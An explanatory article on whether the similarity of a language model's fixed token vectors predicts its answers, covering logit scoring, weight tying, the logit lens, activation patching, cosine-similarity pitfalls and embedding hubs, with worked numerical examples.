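# Whether token-embedding similarity predicts which answers a language model will produce

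## How a language model scores answers, and what the question asks

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a score for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and outputs one entry. To write a sentence, it adds that entry to the passage and runs again. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017. Each vocabulary entry has its own list of numbers, called a vector. Training sets these vectors, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Entries with related meanings or spellings often have vectors that lie close together. The idea that this closeness explains a model's answers, so that a question about France yields "Paris" because "Paris" lies near "France", combines several claims. One of them is true by arithmetic, and the others need evidence.

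### From text to scores

The first step splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, groups of digits or symbols that the model reads and writes as single units. Models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each run of the model produces one token, so the first run scores only the first token of a longer answer.

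The model then looks up a fixed input vector for each token. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, gives typical sizes of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens for vocabularies and 768 to 8,192 dimensions for vectors. Because there are far more tokens than dimensions, the vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some unrelated tokens must have overlapping vectors.

A stack of layers works on these vectors. The vector at one position in the text after one layer is a hidden state, and it depends on the prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic. Each layer adds two updates to the state it receives: an attention update *a*, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and an update *m* from a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms what is already at that position. After L layers the state is

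h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where h_0 is the input vector. (Some models also add a marker of position at the start.) A last normalisation step rescales the result, which gives the final hidden state h.

The model scores each token t using a second fixed vector, the output vector u_t. The token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of u_t and the model's final hidden state. A dot product is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries.

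z_t = u_t · h

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s),

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter here, because the odds of one token against another are exp(z_a − z_b). The program then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) uses the gradient to show that training pushes each token's output vector toward the average hidden state that comes just before that token. The vector is therefore roughly a composite of the contexts in which its token comes next. "Paris" and "London" follow many of the same phrases, so their output vectors should be similar even though the two tokens are alternatives for the same position.

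### One set of vectors or two

Some models use a single matrix for both the input and the output vectors, a practice called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two 2017 papers on recurrent networks, where it improved predictions and saved parameters. GPT-2 and Gemma adopted it. The saving matters most in small models such as Pythia 70M, where the embedding matrices hold over 73% of all parameters. Most larger models no longer use tying. The Qwen3 family uses it in models of up to 4 billion parameters but has separate matrices in those of 8 billion or more. Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 also have separate matrices. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium models that still use tying.

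Whether a model ties its input and output vectors affects what "close" means. In an untied model, the raw distance from an input vector to an output vector carries almost no information. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input vector with its own output vector in untied models and found an average cosine of 0.012 in one version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so the two vectors were nearly perpendicular on average. Guha found much the same in several other untied models. The two sets can still be related, since one could be partly a rotated copy of the other. After the best linear mapping from input to output vectors, the OLMo figure rose to 0.574.

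The distances and angles within these fixed sets of vectors are a model's static geometry. No prompt can change them.

### A worked example

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. The dot product that produces the logits also depends on length, because it equals the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors.

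In a hypothetical model whose vectors have two numbers, the output vector of "Paris" is (1, 0.5) and that of "London" is (1, −0.5). Their dot product is 0.75 and each vector has a squared length of 1.25, so their cosine similarity is 0.6.

By the standards of real models that is usually very close. *LLaCO* (2026) measured token vectors in several pretrained models and found that between 94.8% and 99.9% of pairs had a cosine within 0.1 of zero. At most six pairs in ten thousand lay beyond 0.2. (In some models, most of them tied, Guha found average cosines far above zero, one reason why a bare cosine can mislead.)

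Now suppose that the prompt "The capital of France is" leads to the final hidden state h = (2, 3). The logits are

- Paris: 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5
- London: 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5

The gap between the logits is 3, and exp(3) is about 20, so the odds are about 20 to 1 for Paris. If a prompt about England gives h = (2, −3) instead, the logits swap and the odds become about 20 to 1 for London. The token vectors are fixed, so the cosine between them is still 0.6.

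The two cities' output vectors share the same first number, which adds 2 to both logits in both cases. This raises both cities' scores relative to other tokens but doesn't affect the choice between the two. That choice depends only on the second number, where the vectors differ, and on the sign the layers give to the second number of h.

The length of a token's output vector can matter as much as its angle to h. If a third token, "the", has the output vector (2.5, 0) and h = (2, 3), its logit is 5. This is higher than the logit for Paris, although the cosine between the vector for "the" and h is only 0.55, compared with 0.87 for Paris.

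### Four claims

People who say that embedding similarity predicts a model's answers could mean any of these:

- **(a) The next token is a neighbour of the current one.** This compares the fixed vectors of consecutive tokens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) puts it in a testable form, by linking tokens with similar input vectors into a network and tracing generated text across it.
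- **(b) Answers resemble the words of the prompt.** Here the comparison is between a candidate answer and the whole context, wherever in the context the related word stands.
- **(c) Rival answers with similar output vectors receive similar scores.** The prompt's own words drop out, and the comparison is among the candidates. Similarity does cap the gap between two logits for a hidden state of a given length, but the example shows that a cosine of 0.6 leaves room for odds of 20 to 1.
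- **(d) The winner is the token whose output vector best matches the final hidden state.** If "best matches" means the largest dot product, with vector length counted, this holds by construction. It is the scoring rule in words.

Only (a), (b) and (c) concern static geometry. Claim (d) is about closeness to a vector that the model computes afresh for every prompt. It is easy to confuse with (a) or (b) because all three can be summarized as "the closest token wins". No experiment could refute (d), so it cannot support the idea that a model's answers can be determined from its embedding table.

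### The argument for proximity

In premises, the case for proximity goes like this:

1. Training gives related tokens close vectors.
2. The model scores each answer by a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way.
3. So the answer closest to the prompt wins.

The first two steps are broadly right, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Step 1 compares fixed vectors with one another, while step 2 compares a fixed vector with the final hidden state. Connecting the two requires assuming that the layers between input and output preserve closeness, so that a state that starts near certain tokens ends up near those tokens' neighbours.

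If a model's layers did nothing, they would preserve closeness perfectly. In a tied model, the final hidden state would then be the current token's own vector, possibly rescaled. If the token vectors had similar lengths, the current token would get the highest score, so after "The capital of France is" the model would output "is" repeatedly. To do better than repetition, a model's layers must move the state away from its starting vector.

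There is still something to be said for the premise. Layers add to the hidden state and do not replace it, so the input vector survives as one term in the sum. Leaving the last rescaling aside, the logit splits in the same way:

z_t = u_t · h_0 + u_t · (the sum of all updates)

In a tied model, the first term is exactly the static dot product between the candidate and the current token. Static geometry therefore contributes to the score, and the open question is how much it contributes relative to the other terms. In the invented model, the input vector is (0.4, −0.6) and the updates add up to (1.6, 3.6), for a total of (2, 3). The input vector alone would put London ahead by 0.6, but the updates add 3.6 in Paris's favour, so Paris scores 3 higher overall.

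The starting vector for "France" constrains the prediction even less than this suggests. The model makes its prediction at the last position, where the starting vector belongs to "is". Information about "France" reaches that position only through attention, which multiplies it by learned matrices that can change its direction before adding it in. Whether the layers of real models preserve closeness must therefore be tested, which requires a way to examine the intermediate states.

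### The logit lens

In 2020 a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist proposed one, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*. The method, called the logit lens, takes the hidden state after an intermediate layer and applies the model's final scoring step to it at once. In symbols, the lens at layer ℓ gives

softmax(U · norm(h_ℓ)),

where U is the matrix of output vectors and norm is the model's final normalisation. At the last layer this must reproduce the model's real output exactly, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checked that it did for every prompt. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the same operation as setting every remaining update to zero. Researchers can use the lens to find the settling layer, the earliest layer from which its top token stays the same to the end.

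The post applied the lens to GPT-2, a tied model. The middle layers often gave a passable guess that later layers refined. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate guess was "oreceptor", and the final guess was "oregressive". The early layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes simple guesses, but they almost never looked like the input. The post concluded that the inputs are "immediately converted to a very different representation".

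If that is right, the missing premise fails at the first layer, even in a tied model, where it should be most likely to hold. An addendum to the post softens this finding. When the comparison was with the input, the jump after the first layer was far smaller, and closeness to the input faded unevenly rather than vanishing. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands among about 50,000 tokens, and the rare word "plasma" was preserved strikingly well.

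The lens has known faults that limit what its readings can show. Belrose and colleagues found that it failed to extract plausible predictions from several model families, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers, the opposite of the GPT-2 pattern. Either these models process their inputs differently from GPT-2 or the lens works differently on them, and the lens readings alone are not enough to determine which.

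It also systematically gives some tokens more probability than the finished output does. Belrose and colleagues found that this bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the same measure between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, was 0.0068 bits.

The underlying problem is that a layer can store information in a form the final scoring step cannot decode. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift. To address it, their tuned lens passes each hidden state through a learned linear map plus a constant before scoring, fitted so that the result matches the model's final output. This reduces the bias, but Barez and colleagues point out that a tool trained to match the final output may hide the intermediate steps.

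The lens is least reliable in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats the lens's failure there as well established. In the paper's tests, rare tokens dominated the lens's early-layer predictions, most likely because most tokens in a vocabulary are rare.

Hidden states can also contain information that the logit lens misses. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* studied models that count items badly. A probe, a small predictor trained on hidden states, recovered the correct count almost perfectly (R² of 0.997) from states averaged over the items. The logit lens was right at most 23.4% of the time on the same averaged states, and at most 41.6% of the time at the position where the model gives its answer. The averaged states encoded the count in directions nearly perpendicular to the output vectors.

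### Activation patching

Even a perfect lens would show only what one can read from a hidden state, which may differ from what later layers use. Activation patching tests what they use by changing a hidden state and observing the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs the second to see its normal output. The experimenter then runs the second prompt again, replacing one hidden state with the saved state from the same layer and position. If the output shifts toward "Paris", the saved state was sufficient to produce that answer in the new context.

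Their browser tool also shows that the two methods can give different results. In one demonstration, the lens applied to a layer-20 state at the word "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the shift with the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". This measure suits questions about rival answers because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. In the invented model, a patch that changed (2, 3) to (2, −3) would change the difference between "Paris" and "London" from 3 to −3.

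*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two patching designs by the direction of the copy. "Denoising" copies a state from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not, which tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. "Noising" copies in the other direction, which tests whether the original state was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an answer needs two components, restoring only one does not bring the answer back, but breaking either one destroys it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, and breaking only one leaves the answer intact.

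A null result also doesn't establish that a component is unimportant, because some models contain backup components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. A positive result applies only to whatever differs between the two chosen prompts. For example, patching states from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum can locate the states that represent the landmark, but not those that make the answer a city rather than a country, because both prompts ask for the same kind of thing.

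### What would count as predicting

"Predicts", like "similar", can mean several things. In the strictest sense, the candidate closest in static embedding space is the model's top answer. In a weaker sense, ranking candidates by closeness roughly matches the model's ranking, so its top answer is among the nearest candidates. In the weakest sense, there is only a correlation across many words, with closer ones tending to receive higher probability.

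A measure can pass the weaker tests and fail the strict one. Add "banana" to the invented model, with the output vector (−1, 0.2). For both of the hidden states above it scores below zero and comes last, so someone who knew only that the two cities lie close together and the fruit far off could have guessed much of the ranking. That person would still have no idea whether the answer was Paris or London. (With h = (−2, 3), "banana" would win, so even the ranking holds only for prompts that call for a city.)

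Measured correlations are moderate. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports an earlier result for GPT-2, a correlation of −0.48 between a word's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) and the cosine between its fixed vector and the average vector of the words in its context. Words more similar to their context tended to be less surprising, and similarity accounted for about 23% of the variation in surprisal. This bears on claim (b), but it does not show how often the most similar word was the model's top choice.

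A correlation also does not show that similarity helps produce the answer. Words that often appear together in the training text may acquire similar vectors, and the model learns from the same text that one word follows the other. The similarity and the prediction could both come from the training text, with the vectors playing little part in the prediction. The 2025 paper calls the evidence for a correlation strong but says that there is so far no direct evidence of a causal role.

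Patching tests the causal effect of a hidden state by changing it while leaving the fixed token vectors unchanged. If a patch changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the geometry of those vectors cannot explain the difference between the two runs. The vectors still affect the answer, because the model uses them to convert the hidden state into scores. Testing their effect directly would require changing the vectors and running the same prompts again.

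## What the distance between two token vectors measures

The argument for proximity is based on the premise that training gives related tokens close vectors. Lists of real neighbours partly support this, but the most common relation between neighbours is that they spell the same word.

### What the neighbours are

*Kronecker Embeddings* examined the five nearest input vectors for 20 probe words in six models, the largest of which was DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters. In DeepSeek-V3, all five neighbours of "run" were variants of the same word that differed only in case, spacing or punctuation, and none were related words such as "running", "runner" or "ran". The probes came from four word families. In two of them, the tokenizer split some words into pieces that included a shared token, which inflated the similarities. In the other two, about two thirds of the neighbours were variants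 of the probe in case, spacing or punctuation.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* found a similar pattern with a different method. It built networks of linked tokens for six models, using a separate cosine cutoff for each, and 26–42% of the links joined tokens that differed only in case or surrounding whitespace.

The distance also reflects meaning, but less reliably. In a model of 124 million parameters trained for the Kronecker paper, the neighbours of "nation" included "world", "population", "regime" and "establishment", but also "child" and the fragment "avage". On average, 28% of a probe's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its word family. The layers did not preserve this closeness, at least at this small scale. After two layers, the share fell to 16%, and the neighbours of "nation" were tokens such as "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks".

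Chance alone does not explain the clusters. *Dancing Tokens* compared each model's token vectors with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance, adjusting the cutoff to give the same number of links. The largest connected group held 17–55% of all tokens in the random sets but only 2–13% in the trained models, where the links formed many small, separate clusters. The difference remained when the paper merged all variants of a word into one entry, but the paper could not determine what the remaining clusters encode.

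The premise is true if "related" has a loose meaning, but the argument requires a more specific one that distinguishes facts about the world, such as the link from "France" to "Paris", from other links, such as the one from "run" to "Run".

### Why training produces them

Output vectors end up close when their tokens follow similar contexts, as "Paris" and "London" do. Input vectors are shaped instead by the text that comes after their tokens. Much the same text can follow "Run" and "run", which is presumably why their input vectors are close. By the same reasoning, digits should lie near other digits and closing brackets near other closing brackets.

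Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, makes the idea exact for output vectors. Bayes' rule turns the model's next-token probabilities around and gives, for each token t, a distribution over the contexts x in which that token comes next:

q_t(x) = exp(u_t · h(x) − A(u_t)) · q(x)

Here h(x) is the final hidden state for context x, and q(x) is a weighting of contexts that is the same for every token. The term A(u_t) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The overlap between two such distributions is the sum of √(q_a(x) · q_b(x)) over all contexts. It is 1 if tokens a and b have identical contexts and 0 if they share none. Multiplying out gives

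overlap = exp(−J), with J = [A(u_a) + A(u_b)]/2 − A((u_a + u_b)/2).

J is zero when the two output vectors are identical. As they move apart, J grows at a rate that depends on how sharply A curves. If the curvature always lies between b² and B², then J lies between b²D²/8 and B²D²/8, where D is the ordinary distance between the vectors. When the curvature is 1, a distance of 1 gives an overlap of 0.88 and a distance of 4 gives an overlap of 0.14.

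This concerns the contexts that the model implies. To reach the contexts in real text, Wang's theorem adds an error term. Write H for √(1 − overlap), the Hellinger distance, measured on real text. Then

H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²D²/8)) + √(ε/p)
H ≥ √(1 − exp(−b²D²/8)) − √(ε/p),

where ε is the model's average prediction error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and p is the frequency of the rarer token.

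The theorem assumes softmax scoring, a small ε and the two limits on curvature. The lower limit is harder to satisfy because it requires the hidden states to vary in every direction: the curvature of A in a given direction equals the variance of the hidden states in that direction. If the hidden states never varied in some direction, two output vectors could be far apart in that direction even if their tokens had identical contexts.

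The error term also seriously restricts the result. H cannot exceed 1, so the bounds give no information whenever ε is larger than p. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the average frequency is 0.00001, and at that frequency an ε of 0.001 gives an error term of 10. Wang accepts that the result is unreliable for rare tokens, but most tokens in a real vocabulary could be that rare. In a simulation with 16 groups of artificial tokens, distance and contextual dissimilarity had a rank correlation of 0.79.

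Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the distance between token vectors. Most studies report cosine similarity instead, which, unlike distance, depends on where the origin is.

### A shift that changes no prediction

Suppose that someone adds the same vector c to every output vector in a model. The new logit of token t is

(u_t + c) · h = z_t + c · h.

The extra term c · h is the same for every token, so no probability changes, for any prompt and any c.

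Adding the same vector to two token vectors can greatly change their cosine without changing the distance between them or the difference between their logits. For example, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1. Adding (0, 10) to both gives (1, 10) and (−1, 10). Their dot product is 99 and each has a squared length of 101, so their cosine is now 0.98, but the distance between them is still 2. For the hidden state (2, 3), the logits change from 2 and −2 to 32 and 28, and their difference is still 4.

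In GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, the average cosine between random pairs of token vectors is above 0.9, according to *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, a post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. For GPT-2 Small, a model of similar size, it is about 0.3. Nanda attributes GPT-Neo's high figure to its average token vector, which is so long that a typical token vector has a cosine of about 0.95 with it. Two token vectors that share only this average vector have a cosine of about 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, so the average vector explains nearly all of the apparent similarity.

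GPT-Neo is a tied model, so moving its output vectors would also move its input vectors. But it adds a learned position vector to each input vector, so adding the same vector c to every token vector and subtracting c from every position vector would leave the starting states unchanged. The offset could therefore take any size without affecting the model's output. Nanda guesses that the offset helps to control the scale of the normalisation steps, but has no firm explanation for why models differ so much.

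The offset is much smaller in most of the models in the Kronecker paper. The average cosine was 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M, 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B, and no higher than 0.06 in the other four. The paper treats GPT-OSS-120B as a case of extreme alignment because its average vector has a length of 22, against 2.2 or less in the other models. That reading is doubtful because the model's average cosine of 0.05 implies token vectors with a length of roughly 100, and an offset of 22 is modest by comparison.

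Weight tying may not cause these offsets either. Guha found the highest average cosines mostly in tied models, but those models differed in many other ways. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared small models built to the same OLMo design and found that the tied ones had lower average cosines and more evenly spread vectors.

### Other changes of coordinates

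A constant shift is not the only change that leaves predictions the same. Wang points out that multiplying every final hidden state by an invertible matrix M and every output vector by the inverse transpose of M preserves all the dot products. For example, the output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Multiplying the first entry of every output vector by 10 turns these two into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. If the first entry of every hidden state is also divided by 10, no logit changes.

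In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analysed cosine similarity mathematically in simple linear models. In some of these models, equally good solutions give different cosines. In others, the cosines depend on the regularisation, the penalty that training places on large weights. They warn that deep models combine several kinds of regularisation, which may have unintended effects on cosines.

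A transformer has less freedom than this algebra suggests, because it normalises the state x just before scoring. The usual method in recent models, RMSNorm, divides x by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain. Counting this step separates the changes into several cases:

- **Stretching single coordinates of the output vectors** is exact in an untied model. Multiplying one entry of every output vector by 10 and dividing the matching gain by 10 cancels out, so the example above could occur in a real model.
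- **Rotating everything** is exact if the gains are all equal and every layer's weights rotate too. (In an untied model, unequal gains can first be moved into the output vectors.) A rotation preserves distances and angles, so it does no harm to a neighbour list.
- **Applying a general matrix M to x before the normalisation** is not exact. Even with equal gains and every other part of the network compensated, each logit comes out multiplied by |x| / |Mx|, the ratio of the state's lengths before and after. This factor is the same for all tokens but differs between prompts. The ranking of answers survives, while the odds do not: a factor of one tenth would turn a logit gap of 3 into 0.3, and odds of 20 to 1 into about 1.3 to 1.
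- **Moving tokens by different amounts** can be exact in models such as GPT-2, whose normalisation also subtracts the mean of the state's entries. With equal gains and no added constant, any multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) can join any single output vector without effect. This changes even the distances between tokens.

The constant shift remains exact in all of these models, because c · h is the same for every token no matter how the model computes h.

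Tying the input and output vectors removes much of this freedom, because stretching the output vectors would also change what enters the first layer. The coordinates can still be reordered or have their signs flipped, but this does not affect cosines. In models with position vectors, the same offset can also still be added to every token vector, which does change cosines. Raw cosines are therefore less arbitrary in tied models, though they can still mislead, as they do in GPT-Neo.

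### Choosing an inner product

If the ordinary dot product between two output vectors depends on arbitrary coordinates, one remedy is to define a product that does not, such as the causal inner product Park and colleagues proposed in 2023.

Their starting point, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) recounts it, is that some concepts correspond to directions. The direction for gender, for instance, would be the difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king", and of other such pairs. Concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are called causally separable. Park and colleagues require their directions to be perpendicular. Their concrete proposal is

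⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent recipe called whitening: multiply every output vector by Σ^(−1/2), which equalises the spread in all directions, and then take ordinary dot products. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general form, which subtracts a constant vector first and transforms the hidden states in the opposite way so that the model's predictions stay the same.

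This product has the advantage of staying the same when the coordinates are stretched or mixed, because Σ changes in a way that cancels the effect. In the earlier example, the product of (10, 1) and (10, −1) would be the same before and after the stretch.

This stability does not make the product unique. Park and colleagues compute Σ by drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, which gives a rare fragment as much weight as "the". Weighting tokens by frequency would give a different product that is just as stable. Wang's theorem points to yet another choice. Since the curvature of A is the covariance C of the hidden states, the natural measure there is

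(u_a − u_b)ᵀ C (u_a − u_b),

the variance of the logit difference between a and b across contexts. This is also immune to changes of coordinates and has a direct meaning for predictions. Its cost is that someone must run the model on text to measure C, and the answer depends on which text. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) draws the general lesson that the hypothesis of concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same.

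### Vector length

Lopardo and colleagues plotted the lengths of OLMo-1B's vectors against token frequency after 10,000 training steps. In the untied version, output vectors were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences, and somewhat shorter beyond that. The tied version's vectors followed the same pattern, while the untied input vectors had barely changed in length since the start of training. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it discards information about frequency that the model uses when it scores tokens.

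Distance depends on both the lengths and the directions of the vectors, and it can confuse the two. *LLaCO*, a paper on generating text by gradually removing noise from token vectors, shows how. Suppose one token is at (4, 0) and a rival is at (1, 1). A state at (2, 0) points exactly toward the first token, with a cosine of 1, but it is closer to the rival (1.4 versus 2) because the rival's vector is shorter. LLaCO therefore ranks candidates by cosine.

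Length also depends on the zero point. In the earlier example, adding (0, 10) increased both vectors' lengths from 1 to about 10 without affecting any prediction.

### Hubs

Some tokens are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) defines a hub as a point that is among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 other points.

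Hubs can arise without any meaningful similarity. When vectors have many dimensions, the distances between random points fall in a narrow range. Nielsen and colleagues drew 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions, and most were around 25, with none below 20. Any point slightly closer to the centre than the rest then becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, though it is still far from all of them.

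One study looked for hubs, tokens that are among the nearest neighbors of unusually many others, in the output vectors of five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. By distance, the top hubs were mostly junk: long runs of spaces in Pythia, a padding token and "madeupword0000" in OPT, and Cyrillic fragments in Mistral. Whether a token was a hub did not correlate with its frequency. In three of the models, the distances did not bunch as expected, so the cause of the hubs there is unclear. *Dancing Tokens* found much the same among input vectors. At least 99 of the top 100 hubs in each model contained no letter or digit, and most were punctuation fused with a line break. Random vectors with matched covariance produced a similar number of hubs, so the presence of hubs is not evidence of anything learned.

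Nielsen and colleagues then applied the same test to hidden states and output vectors, which the model does compare. For each of 50,000 contexts, they counted the ten most probable next tokens as its neighbours. Hubs appeared again, some of them neighbours of more than 10,000 contexts, but these were "the", "and", commas and line breaks. Tokens that were more frequent in the text tended to be neighbours of more contexts, with correlations of at least 0.63. The hubs were also useful guesses, since on one dataset Pythia's top choice was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not. The tokens whose vectors are closest to many other token vectors are thus largely different from those that the model rates as probable in many contexts.

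### Tied, edited and fixed vectors

Lopardo and colleagues compared the tied OLMo-1B with an untied version to test whether a tied model's vectors are shaped more by their use as input or as output. After the best linear mapping, the tied vectors had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied output vectors and 0.525 with the untied input vectors. Early in the training of a tied model, about 70% of the gradient came from the output side. When they multiplied the input-side gradients by five, the cosine early in training rose from 0.216 to 0.222 with the untied input vectors and fell from 0.384 to 0.369 with the output vectors. These changes support their explanation that the larger output gradients pull the tied vectors toward the output vectors, but the effect is small and comes from single training runs. On this evidence, the closeness of two token vectors in a tied model mostly reflects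 the contexts in which the model predicts those tokens, and only partly how it processes them as input.

Untied input vectors change slowly during training. After 20,000 steps, OLMo-1B's input vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with their random initial values, compared with 0.56 for its output vectors. Much of the input vectors' geometry at that stage therefore still came from random initialization.

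*Dancing Tokens* tested whether a model needs the links between neighbouring tokens. It turned every input vector of Qwen3-8B about 8 degrees away from the token's neighbours in the network, which deleted 92% of the links. Turning the vectors by the same angle in a random direction deleted only 9%. The model remained fluent after both edits, and on two prompts the paper could not distinguish the results by repetition, settling depth or any of its other measures. The links themselves do not seem to matter much, although two prompts are a small sample and each vector stayed close enough to its old position for the layers to process it as the same token.

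A model can also predict well without input neighbours that have related meanings, at least at the 124-million-parameter scale. *Kronecker Embeddings* replaces the input table with a fixed code for each token's spelling, followed by one learned linear map. Neighbours under this code have similar spellings, so "run" is near "rund" and "ron", and "compute" is near "commute". In three pairs of training runs at that scale, these models reached a loss 2.5% lower than tied models with ordinary vectors. The gain may have another cause, because the new design also gave the model a separate output matrix, and the paper did not include an untied model with ordinary vectors for comparison. Wholly random vectors would be a harsher test, but the paper used them only as a baseline for neighbour lists, not to train a model.

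### Corrections

The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts the average vector from every vector before taking cosines. This exactly removes any constant shift, because the average shifts by the same amount. The Kronecker paper treats centring as essential, since without it related and random pairs can look equally similar. But the result depends on which tokens are included in the average. If only the two tokens being compared are included, the cosine between any two distinct vectors is −1. An average over the whole vocabulary is far more stable, though rare fragments dominate it. Centring also doesn't correct for stretched coordinates.

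Whitening corrects the stretching, but it also magnifies directions in which the vectors hardly differ, and some of those differences may be noise. A milder option, which the Kronecker paper attributes to Mu and Viswanath (2018), is to centre the vectors and then remove the few directions in which they vary most. These directions largely encode frequency, so removing them makes neighbour lists reflect meaning more closely, but it also discards frequency information that affects the model's scores.

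Nielsen and colleagues recommend handling hubs with methods that adjust each distance for how crowded a token's surroundings are. The adjusted neighbor lists contain fewer irrelevant tokens, but the model makes no such adjustment when it scores tokens.

Merging variants of the same word, as *Dancing Tokens* did, prevents the similarity between "run" and "Run" from being counted as evidence about meaning. Comparing the remaining structure with random vectors of matched covariance then shows how much of it would arise by chance. Testing whether the model's layers use that structure requires an intervention like the Qwen3-8B edit, but on many more prompts and with larger changes to the vectors.

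## Whether the next token is a neighbour of the current one

The claim that the next token is a neighbour of the current one, claim (a) above, has its best chance in a model with no layers at all. Such a model looks up the input vector e_s of the current token s and scores it at once against every output vector:

z_t = u_t · e_s

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied this zero-layer model as a first step toward larger ones. They call this term the direct path because it runs from the input vector to the output vectors without passing through any layer. Every transformer has this term, which is the first in the split of the logit given earlier and depends only on the current token.

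### Tied vectors tend to return the same token

With tied vectors of similar length, a model without layers would repeat the current token. Another token t can score higher than the current token s only if |e_t| cos θ is greater than |e_s|, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so t's vector must be longer than s's.

Aryaman Arora tried this on two tied models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and described the result in a comment under *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 post by Neel Nanda. In GPT-2, the top-scoring token was almost always the input token. In GPT-Neo, it was always the token with the longest vector, whatever the input. GPT-Neo's vectors share a large offset, so the cosines between them are nearly equal and length decides the ranking. The check was informal, with no percentages given, and its formula multiplies the token vectors directly, leaving out the position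 vectors and the final normalisation.

The second handicap of a tied direct path is that a dot product is the same in both directions. "Obama" gets the same logit after "Barack" as "Barack" gets after "Obama", apart from any rescaling by the normalisation. Predicting text requires treating those two cases very differently, so the layers of a tied model must account for word order.

### Untied vectors can store what follows what

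With separate matrices, the input vector of "Barack" can have a large dot product with the output vector of "Obama" while the reverse pairing has a small one. Elhage and colleagues point out that a zero-layer model can at best approximate the log-likelihoods of bigrams (pairs of consecutive tokens), so that its scores match, up to a constant, the logarithms of how often each token follows the current one in the training text. In a full model, other components predict much of this, and the direct path often seems to handle pairs that general grammar does not explain, such as their example of "Barack" and "Obama". There is therefore no reason for the output matrix to undo the input matrix, which is consistent with the near-zero cosines that Lopardo and colleagues found between a token's input and output vectors in untied models.

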